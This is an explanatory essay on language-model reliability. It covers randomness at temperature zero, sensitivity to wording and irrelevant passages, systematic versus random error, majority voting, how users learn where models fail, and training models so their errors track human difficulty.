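The randomness in sampling is deliberate, and a setting called temperature controls it. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right digit a probability of 90 percent and a wrong digit 10 percent. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the wrong digit one time in ten. At 0.7, the odds in favour of the right digit rise from 9 to 1 to about 23 to 1, so the software picks the wrong one about 4 percent of the time. At zero, it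 always picks the right digit because that is the more probable one.

A low temperature helps only if the right token is the most probable one. If a wrong digit had a probability of 60 percent, a temperature of zero would make the model choose it every time.

A model's answers to the same input can vary even at temperature zero, where in principle they should always be the same. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose true sum is 1.0043, in a 16-bit number format common in language models. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1.

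The order of the additions can change because companies process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size affects how the hardware groups the additions. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a different result when the same request is processed in another. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Fixing the seed, the starting number for the random choices, makes sampling repeatable but doesn't remove these numerical differences.

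*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences can change which token ranks first when the top two are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. Once the two runs had produced different words, the rest of their output could differ too.

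Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The accuracy of a reasoning-trained 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on a 2024 mathematics competition, which is less than three of the 30 questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point, partly because chance differences average out over a longer test. Using 32-bit numbers removed the variation on the competition. The reasoning-trained models generally varied more than the ordinary ones because they write thousands of tokens and have more chances to diverge.

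### Stability across fifteen wordings

Zhou and colleagues used their 15 wordings of each question to measure prompt sensitivity. Their indicator of prompting stability combines two probabilities:

s₁ = P(correct in another wording | correct in this one)

s₂ = P(not correct in another wording | not correct in this one)

Prompting stability = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

The researchers choose the "other" wording at random from all 15, so it can be the same one again. The result lies between 0.5 and 1, and they rescale it from 0 to 100. They also calculate a version that separates incorrect answers from everything else, so a change from a correct answer to a refusal doesn't count as instability.

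Three imaginary models show what the indicator measures. Each answers ten questions in 15 wordings and is right 80 percent of the time.

| Results on the ten questions | s₁ | s₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight right in every wording, two wrong in every wording | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Five right in every wording, five right in 9 of the 15 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 25 |
| All ten right in 12 of the 15 wordings | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

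A high score means that wording rarely matters, not that the answers are right. The indicator can also give very accurate models a low score. If a model answers 100 questions in 15 wordings and makes a single mistake, it scores about 7. If it instead gets one question wrong in all 15 wordings and the rest right, it makes 15 times as many errors but scores 100.

The base models were more sensitive to wording than the tuned ones, and highly so even on addition, where the request is hard to misunderstand. GPT-3 and the untuned LLaMA models sometimes answered easy questions correctly, but only when the wording was carefully chosen. Overall, models were not much more sensitive to wording on harder questions. The tuned models were still sensitive in places, at both easy and hard levels.

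Some wordings also went against the general trend, with fewer errors on hard questions but more on easy ones. This could mislead a user choosing a prompt. Suppose a model answers 99 percent of easy questions and 40 percent of hard ones correctly with one wording, and 96 and 55 percent with another. A user who compares the wordings on hard questions, where mistakes are common enough to notice, will choose the second and quadruple the errors on easy questions. It is unclear how often this would happen. With 15 wordings, 32 models and 30 groups of questions per benchmark, a few wordings would go against the trend by chance.

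Newer models handle at least some changes of wording better, as GPT-5 did with reworded instructions. But even the best models were inconsistent across the closely related prompts in Humanity's First Exam.

### An irrelevant passage in an economics problem

Researchers can also change a question by adding irrelevant information. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) did this with grade-school word problems and found that one added clause could cut accuracy by up to 65 percent. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, cites that result and tests 38 newer models on much harder material.

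The test has 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single verified answer. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each problem with an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The models answered both versions with and without a request to explain their answer, five times each at temperature zero.

The extra passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59 to 46 percent, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the drop caused by the passage. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The wrong answers were hard to spot because they still came with explanations, and those explanations supported the final answer almost as often as they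 did without the passage.

In separate requests, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the results by each model's rating of the original version.

| Model's own rating | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost | Never solved without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
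| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 26% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 21% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 17% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 16% | 42.3% |

The passage hurt performance most on the problems that the models rated easiest. This is partly because a model that never solves a problem can't do any worse on it, and such cases made up 42 percent of the hardest group but only 14 percent of the easiest. Across all the data, the loss shrank by 1.8 points for each extra point of rated difficulty. When Akimitsu removed the cases that a model solved less than half the time, the figure fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It is therefore uncertain whether the loss shrinks as rated difficulty rises, but nothing suggests that problems a model rates as easy are less affected by distraction.

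Akimitsu adds that these are the problems a human reviewer is least likely to check. The experiment can't show this, because only models rated the problems and no people attempted them. Few people would call any graduate economics problem easy, and the same passages might mislead economists too. The results are stronger evidence that models are fragile than that they fail where people would succeed.

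The evidence for the title's claim about confidence is also weak. Models rated the problems with the extra passage as easier by 0.18 points out of 10, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

Each model answered every version five times, so the experiment also measured how much answers varied between runs. Akimitsu's consistency score is (5 − a)/5, where a is the number of times the final answer changed over the five runs. Even at temperature zero, the score averaged about 0.87, which is roughly two changes in every three sets of five answers. Some changes may have come from the service that routed requests to the models, since different providers can run the same model differently.

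The extra passage made models that reason by default slightly less consistent and models with no reasoning mode slightly more consistent. The score changed by less than 0.02 in either direction, which is less than one change of answer in ten sets of five, and only five of the models had no reasoning mode. Akimitsu overstates this small effect by describing models with no reasoning mode as settling on one wrong answer while reasoning models waver.

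### Systematic and random error

Whether a model fails on a question every time or only sometimes matters a great deal to users, even if its accuracy is the same. Suppose two models each get 95 percent of easy questions right. The *fixed* model always fails on the same 5 percent. The *scattered* model has a 5 percent chance of failing on each question each time it is asked.

Statisticians separate these kinds of error by splitting the total into a systematic part, called squared bias, and a random part, called variance:

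error = bias² + variance

If a model gets a question wrong with probability q, and a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, the split is:

q = q² + q(1 − q)

For a question that the fixed model always gets wrong, q is 1, so the error is entirely systematic. The scattered model has a q of 0.05 on every question. The systematic part is 0.0025 and the random part is 0.0475, so 95 percent of its error is random.

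Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this kind of split to study whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and calculated what share of the total error was random. For the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the error counted as random there comes from sensitivity to the prompt.

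The random share of error rose with the length of the models' reasoning on every kind of task. Models reason longer on questions that are harder for them, so this could mean that errors on hard questions are more random. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the researchers divided the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer answers had a larger random share of error, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

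A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that even this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning makes models erratic. A short argument might support only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one could support any of them. The link between long reasoning and erratic answers would then come from the questions. Either way, unusually long reasoning is a sign that another attempt might give a different answer. But if the critic is right, making a model reason more briefly might not make it steadier. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

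The researchers judged a question's difficulty by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about it. On easy general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and a smaller share of those errors was random. But on the hardest questions, the random share tended to rise with model size, though the trend was noisy.

This is a mixed result for anyone hoping to trust a model's answers to easy questions. The errors that remain on those questions may increasingly be ones the model repeats, so asking again would not reveal them. But mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because an improving model will give the right answer to a wrongly marked question every time, and the test will record a systematic error. The models are also the ones Hägele and colleagues used in the summer of 2025, and the best models' failures on Humanity's First Exam looked intermittent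 rather than systematic.

A model can have a large random share and still rarely fail. If it made one random error in a million answers, its random share would be almost 100 percent. Hägele and colleagues call the measure "incoherence", and *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, another LessWrong post, objects that the name is easily confused with the word's ordinary meaning. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that the name was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency".

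### What a majority vote can fix

A user can reduce random error by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The table shows how well this works for the fixed and scattered models, and for a *mixed* model that is also 95 percent accurate. Out of every 100 questions, the mixed model always gets 90 right, gets another five wrong 80 percent of the time, and gets the last five wrong 20 percent of the time.

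| Model | Error, one answer | Systematic part | Random part | Error, best of three | Error, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Scattered | 5% | 0.25% | 4.75% | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| Mixed | 5% | 3.4% | 1.6% | 5% | 5% |

For the scattered model, a vote of three fails only if at least two answers are wrong:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

Taking the majority answer from five runs reduces the errors from 50 in every 1,000 questions to about one. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that all the wrong answers are the same. If the wrong answers differ, they may not form a majority, and the user will see that something is wrong.

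Voting doesn't change the fixed model's accuracy, because every vote is the same. It doesn't improve the mixed model's accuracy either, although about a third of that model's error is random. Voting makes the model's most common answer to each question more likely, whether or not that answer is right. With five votes, the mixed model's error rate rises from 80 to 94 percent on questions it usually gets wrong and falls from 20 to 6 percent on those it usually gets right, and the changes cancel out.

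Voting, which keeps a model's most frequent answer across repeated trials, can make some answers worse. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models ten times whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical. The models were right only 57 percent of the time and tended to say yes. Voting raised the share of yeses from 75 to 85 percent, improving accuracy on grammatical sentences and lowering it on ungrammatical ones. People who judged the same sentences ten times were more consistent than the models on the ungrammatical ones, though they could have remembered some of their earlier answers. The models are now several generations old, but voting would have the same effect on any model with a strong enough bias towards one answer.

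Hägele and colleagues tested a related method on o4-mini, averaging the probabilities from several answers to science questions instead of counting votes. The random part of the error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the systematic part stayed the same. They point out that averaging is often impractical when a model takes actions, since it can't always undo one attempt and try another.

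Differences between runs can reveal errors even without a vote. If a user asks the scattered model each question three times, the answers will differ on about 14 percent of questions. All three will be wrong on only about one question in 8,000, so checking just the questions with differing answers would catch nearly every error. The fixed model gives the same answer every time, so a user who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will trust all of its mistakes.

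However, a user could learn to avoid the fixed model's failures if they had something visible in common. If they were all sums involving pounds, shillings and pence, anyone who knew this could do those sums another way and rely on the model for the rest. Without a visible pattern, the user could only remember individual questions, which would not help with a new one. Users can't learn to avoid the scattered model's failures, because it is equally likely to fail on every question.

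Failures that depend on wording fall between these cases. At temperature zero, repeating the same prompt will usually repeat the error, so taking a majority vote over several answers is useful only if the user varies the wording. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 12 of 15 wordings. A user who picks one wording at random has a 20 percent chance of getting a wrong answer. Taking the majority answer from three different wordings lowers that to about 8 percent, and using five lowers it to about 2 percent. But if an irrelevant passage misleads the model, new wordings that keep the passage may all lead to the same mistake.

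## Whether users can learn where a model fails

If a model's failures follow a consistent pattern, people can use that pattern instead of human difficulty to decide what to check, but only if they can learn it. Experiments with simple systems suggest that they can if the pattern is easy to describe and the system follows it consistently. Language models often fail in ways that are neither easy to describe nor consistent.

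### Learning to distrust small circles

In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to study whether users can learn where a model fails. Online workers decided whether objects on a production line were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, so accepting paid only when Marvin had more than an 80 percent chance of being right.

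The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, and workers weren't supposed to learn it. Workers could get a high score only by learning where Marvin failed, and the game gave feedback after every object. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. The worker made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds or so.

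Each version of the game had 25 workers. Workers earned more when a single description, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's failures than when the failures required two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns.

Workers also learned more slowly when Marvin's errors were less consistent. They still improved with practice in versions where Marvin was wrong about only 85 or 70 percent of the objects in the failing group and never wrong about any others. When Marvin was wrong about 85 percent of the failing group and 15 percent of everything else, they barely improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in a typical round.

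The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Outside the failing group, accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors there, so even a worker who knew the pattern perfectly had little to gain from using it. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying. This may have excluded some who tried and failed to learn, which would make the patterns look easier to learn than they were.

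Users of a language model have a harder time learning where it fails than Marvin's workers did. A prompt has far more features than a coloured shape, some errors are random, and people often miss wrong answers. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of question, and one in 200 of a person's questions is of that kind. After 1,000 questions, the person has received five wrong answers to such questions. If they noticed half of them, they have two or three examples to use in guessing what the failures have in common.

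Knowing when a system fails can help people prevent the failures, as well as decide when to ignore the system. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a battle game with AI helpers that had deliberately planted faults. One helper stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this could lure the enemies elsewhere and keep using the helper. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent system may therefore make a better teammate than a more capable but complicated one.

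### Errors on easy tasks and errors on hard ones

Marvin's small circles were no harder for people than its large squares, so the boundary workers learned was unrelated to human difficulty. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely less on a tool that fails on easy tasks than on one that fails on hard tasks.

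The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. They wrote their own prompts but didn't see the results until the end.

People bid less for a tool that had made more errors. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The average was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely or never followed news and other material about AI did bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

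Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing whether a tool's abilities match what people expect from whether people can see clearly where those abilities end. People know what a calculator can do, for example, even though it is nothing like a person. In the experiment, the pattern "fails on simple diagrams" was about as easy to notice as "fails on complex diagrams", so both groups may have understood the tool's limits equally well. The researchers expect errors with no noticeable pattern to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks.

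However, average bids can't show whether people used what they had learned. Someone who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams should bid less for those than for complex ones, and someone who saw the reverse should do the opposite, but their average bids could be the same. The average bid also fell by only 6 cents when the tool's errors rose from one in ten to five in ten, although the expected reward fell by 20 cents. Participants may have thought that their own prompts would work better or worse than the ones they had watched.

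There is still little evidence on whether users can learn where a model fails. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI errors.

### Updates that break what users have learned

Even if a model's failures follow a simple, consistent pattern, learning it helps users only until the pattern changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a user's trust as a map of which inputs the system will get right and which it will get wrong. Users build this map over many interactions, and a new version of the system can suddenly make it wrong.

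In related work, which Bansal and colleagues summarise, the compatibility of an update is the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = inputs both versions get right / inputs the old version got right

Suppose an old model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a user has learned to check exactly the 200 it gets wrong. A new model gets 900 right. If these include all of the original 800, its compatibility is 100 percent. If they include only 720 of those 800, plus 180 of the other 200, its compatibility is 90 percent. The table shows the results for the user, with Marvin's payoffs for accepted answers.

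| Model and user | Model's errors | Errors the user accepts | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 0 | $32 |
| Fully compatible update, user's habits unchanged | 100 | 0 | $32 |
| 90 percent compatible update, user's habits unchanged | 100 | 80 | $16 |
| Either update, after the user has learned the new pattern | 100 | 0 | $36 |

The 90 percent compatible update halves the number of errors but also halves the user's earnings, because most of the remaining errors are on questions the user has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues similarly found in practice that an update that made a system more accurate could make people and the system perform worse together. They recommend that developers penalise new errors on inputs where users have learned to trust the system, even if this slightly reduces accuracy.

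### Guessing from one answer to the next

Most users see a few of a model's answers and guess from them how it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether a model had answered a different question correctly, and revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles.

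For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they used what they knew about the subject and the difficulty. In one pair, a correct answer to a basic question about colours had little effect on expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them. This is sensible if errors are more likely on questions people find harder, since someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a harder one. The reasoning goes wrong with a model like Llama-2 70B, one of those in the study. The model correctly tracked one player's position through a series of swaps in a football team, then failed on an almost identical question about another player.

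Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how a better model can serve people worse. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The second model is right whenever the first is, and on other questions too. But users who see it solve multivariable problems may conclude that it can do all mathematics.

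Suppose there are 100 questions of each type, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses 4, as with Marvin. Users of the first model give it only arithmetic and gain 100 points. Users of the second give it all 300 questions, get 200 right and 100 wrong, and score 200 − 400 = −200 points. If wrong answers lost no points, users of the second model would score 200, twice as many as users of the first.

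To find out whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored people's expectations against eight models' answers. If b is a person's belief that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score for one question is:

score = y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

The weight α sets how much it matters to doubt wrong answers. A weight of 1 suits someone who uses a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, while 99 suits someone who uses it only when they are 99 percent sure it is right. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the eight models.

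| How sure the user has to be | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scores best of the eight models at 50 percent and worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can make people overconfident where mistakes have serious consequences.

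The reversal is weak evidence for that conclusion. At 99 percent, the best and worst models differ by only 0.013. The scores also rely on beliefs estimated by BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the survey answers. Each model's score uses only 500 sampled pairs of questions.

A more serious problem is that the rescaling removes the number of errors from the comparison. At the 99 percent setting, the score is close to the average doubt people had about the questions a model got wrong, a little under 40 percent for all eight models. A model with a tenth as many wrong answers could get the same score, so GPT-4 could come last and still give its users the fewest wrong answers. The calculus example shows that a more capable model can do more harm, but the table doesn't show that GPT-4 did.

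A smaller experiment supports the idea that people judge models as they would judge other people. Respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a model had given them. When a person had given the answers, the more confident respondents were that the next answer would be right, the more often it was. For models, the relationship was less clear. The human answers came from only 15 people, so the result is suggestive at best.

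### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) named the "jagged technological frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant worked either without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Senior staff at the firm designed the tasks to resemble the consultants' normal work.

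On 18 tasks that the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced better work than those without it. On one complex management problem, which the researchers chose because they judged it beyond GPT-4, consultants with AI were 19 percent less likely to reach the correct solution.

The consultants were working in their own field. The tasks on either side of the frontier seemed about equally difficult, so how hard a task looked didn't help them decide whether to use AI for it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants relied on the model too much because they couldn't see where its abilities ended.

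The experiment does not show that consultants couldn't learn where the model fails, because it included only one problem outside the frontier and they had no second one on which to apply the lesson. One problem also can't show how common such problems are in consulting, especially when the researchers chose it so that the model would fail. And their frontier separates tasks on which AI improves people's work from tasks on which AI makes that work worse, so a task can fall outside it even if the model often succeeds, as long as people do better alone.

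The experiment is also older than its publication date suggests. *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, but the working paper appeared in September 2023, less than a year after generative AI became widely available to the public (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). A current model might well solve the problem that GPT-4 got wrong. A consultant who had learned not to use AI for such problems would then be losing time, and would have to learn the new model's weak points from scratch. Anthis and colleagues' experiment is newer, but it took place online and the researchers planted the errors, so it can't show how professionals cope with the real failures of current models.

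### Why users meet more errors than the average suggests

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* gives a mathematical account of why failures may be hard to find and why larger models might not end the problem. Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number. This number changes randomly along the line, so the further apart two tasks are, the more their answers tend to differ.

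The AI system knows the correct answer at some points, which lie along the line at random. For a task between two known points, it draws a straight line between their answers and reads off an estimate. If the known points are at a and b, the expected squared error at a task x between them is:

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 8, it is 0.875 for a task one unit from either end and 2 in the middle. In a gap of length 2, it never exceeds 0.5. The average error over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

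Long gaps also contain more tasks than short ones. Gans compares the system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the long spans sag. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average length of the span they are standing on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points lie at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error is twice what one would calculate from the average gap.

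In this account, a larger model knows more points. The table shows what happens to the bridge when the number of supports doubles.

| | Original bridge | Twice as many supports |
|---|---|---|
| Spans | 2 m and 8 m | 1 m and 4 m |
| Average span | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| Average span under a walker's feet | 6.8 m | 3.4 m |
| Average squared error for a user | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Share of the distance on long spans | 80% | 80% |

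The error halves, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones, and users still spend 80 percent of their time on the long spans. In this sense, more knowledge improves quality without changing how uneven it is.

But although the relative unevenness stays the same, the difference between the spans falls from 6 metres to 3. A user who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres would be unsafe on the long spans of the original bridge but safe everywhere on the new one. Enough scaling therefore solves the problem for users with a fixed tolerance, and the surprising failures persist only for users who need ever greater accuracy.

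The inspection paradox also depends on people's tasks falling evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about common subjects, and models know those subjects best, users will meet fewer errors than this calculation implies. The calculation doesn't show that real error rates are double those on benchmarks, because a benchmark that sampled tasks the way users do would already give the long gaps their full weight.

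Work on compatibility shows that updates can introduce new errors. It is therefore also optimistic to assume that a larger system keeps all of the smaller one's known points and adds new ones. Under that assumption, expected error never rises on any task, so no update can invalidate what users have learned.

The model also puts a value on knowing where the errors are. Using the system on a task is worth 1 − σ²(x)/q, where q is the largest squared error at which the user still breaks even. Doing without it is worth 0. A "blind" user, who can't tell good tasks from bad ones, must use the system for everything or nothing. A "calibrated" user knows σ²(x) for each task and uses the system only where it helps. With randomly placed known points, the results depend only on the ratio of q to the average error. Working out Gans's formulas for four ratios gives these average values per task:

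| Tolerance divided by average error | Blind use for every task | Calibrated use | Gain from knowing, if a blind user may also abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Less than 0.01 |

Knowing where a system fails helps most when its average error is about as large as the user can tolerate. It is almost no help once the average error is several times smaller than that. The same system can be in the first row for a lawyer and in the last row for someone drafting a birthday message, because the lawyer can tolerate much less error.

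Perfect knowledge of this kind is a benchmark, but real users have to learn from experience. Gans shows that this learning is slow when tasks vary in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. The first effect also appeared on a small scale in the game with Marvin, where workers did worse with each added feature even though the rule they had to learn was no more complicated.

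## Whether training can make errors follow human difficulty

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed training language models for difficulty concordance, but nobody appears to have done so directly. Researchers have since tried related kinds of training, mostly to teach models to decline questions they would get wrong.

### An objective built from human difficulty

Zhou and colleagues suspect that scaling and tuning could work better if developers pursued different aims. Larger bodies of training text tend to include more difficult examples, which may outweigh simple ones in the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Tuning has also usually penalised answers that hedge. They suggest adding two goals to the loss: higher concordance and fewer wrong answers that people accept as right. This would require much larger collections of human difficulty ratings and of people's attempts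 to check answers. AI supervisors trained on those data could then tune models toward "the right level of avoidance" instead of none.

Zhou and colleagues don't give a formula. As an illustration, training could maximise a model's capability Ψ minus a penalty for its spread S, the two quantities behind the generality metric:

score = Ψ − λS

The weight λ sets how much concordance counts. The table shows this score for an invented model on the ten-level difficulty scale and for two versions of the model that training could produce.

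| Model | Right at the five easiest levels | Right at the five hardest | Spread | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 50% | 3.32 | 3.7 | −6.3 |
| Easy errors fixed | 100% | 50% | 2.50 | 5.0 | −2.5 |
| Hard questions failed | 90% | 0% | 1.50 | 3.0 | −1.5 |

With a weight of 1, fixing the easy errors gives the best score. With a weight of 4, the model with the best score fails every hard question and still gets one easy question in ten wrong. If training can't fix the easy errors, failing the hard questions scores better than no change once the weight exceeds about 1.4.

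A safer objective would penalize every error, even on hard questions, but penalize errors on easy questions more. With a penalty of 5 points per error at the five easiest levels and 1 point at the others, the three models lose 5, 2.5 and 7.5 points for every ten questions. This objective would train models toward a safe region instead of concordance.

Training could use the records of people checking answers in a similar way, by multiplying the penalty for each error by the chance that a person would accept it. A wrong anagram would receive a small penalty because most people would notice it, while a misplaced item in a reformatted list would receive a larger one.

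### Why easy questions count for little in training

Current reinforcement learning does almost the opposite of penalizing errors on easy questions more heavily. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers whose reward is above the group's average more likely. If all the answers are right, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. With groups of eight, this happens 92 percent of the time on a question the model gets right 99 percent of the time.

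Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive how strongly a question pushes a model towards one of two kinds of response. When the two kinds are right and wrong answers, the average push in their formula is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. A question that the model gets right half the time therefore pushes the model about 25 times as strongly as one it gets right 99 percent of the time. Developers could offset this by giving easy questions more weight or sampling many more answers to them.

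Some developers remove easy questions from the training data. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) follows a published training recipe that starts with 12,000 mathematics problems and keeps the 8,890 with a difficulty rating of at least 3. This saves computation, but it also removes the easy problems that would be needed to train a model to be reliable below a given difficulty.

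*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) also selects training examples by difficulty, but defines difficulty as the number of training steps a model needs to learn an example. The resulting difficulty ranking was consistent across ten runs with different models and data. It may not match what people find hard, so selecting examples this way doesn't target inputs people find easy.

### Difficulty that researchers can read inside a model

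Lugoloobi and Russell mainly studied whether models represent human difficulty at all. For each of 60 models, they trained probes to predict a problem's difficulty from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity before it began its answer. They used 500 problems from each mathematics set and tested each probe on problems left out of its training. The table gives the range of rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty.

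| Problems | Source of the difficulty scores | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC mathematics competitions | People's results | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Codeforces programming contests | People's results | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K school word problems | Language models' results | 0.37 | 0.58 |

The researchers conclude that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for other models. But the sets also differ in subject and level. School word problems probably cover a narrower range of difficulty than competition problems, which would make them harder to rank whether the scores came from people or models.

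The 0.82 correlation on competition problems came from a model with only half a billion parameters, which would presumably fail most of them. Recognising a hard problem may take little more than noticing the vocabulary of an advanced topic. None of the three sets consists of tasks as elementary as counting mugs, so the correlations provide little evidence about the easiest inputs.

To test whether this information affects answers, the researchers added multiples of the probe's "difficulty" direction to the activity of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, as it generated answers. Steering the model towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of difficulty, shortened the answers and made the model write more code. In the paper's example, the unsteered model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it ran out of space, while the steered one reached the correct answer, 64. Much of the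 gain may therefore come from stopping such repetition in one small model. Higher accuracy at every level also doesn't mean that the model stopped making errors on easy problems.

They then trained the same model with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 500 problems from 64.7 to a peak of 76.2 percent. Probes for human difficulty stayed as accurate or improved, while those for model-based difficulty lost up to half their accuracy in some layers. After accounting for training length, versions of the model with more accurate human-difficulty probes still tended to solve more problems. All of these versions came from a single run, so the link could be specific to it. Training rewarded correct answers, not concordance, and left out the easiest problems.

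### Why representing difficulty doesn't prevent easy errors

A model can represent that a problem is easy for people and still lack a step needed to solve it. For example, it could represent that counting the r's in a word is easy for people without having access to the letters. Training also has to make the model's answers depend on this information. The probe shows only that a researcher can extract the information, not that the model uses it.

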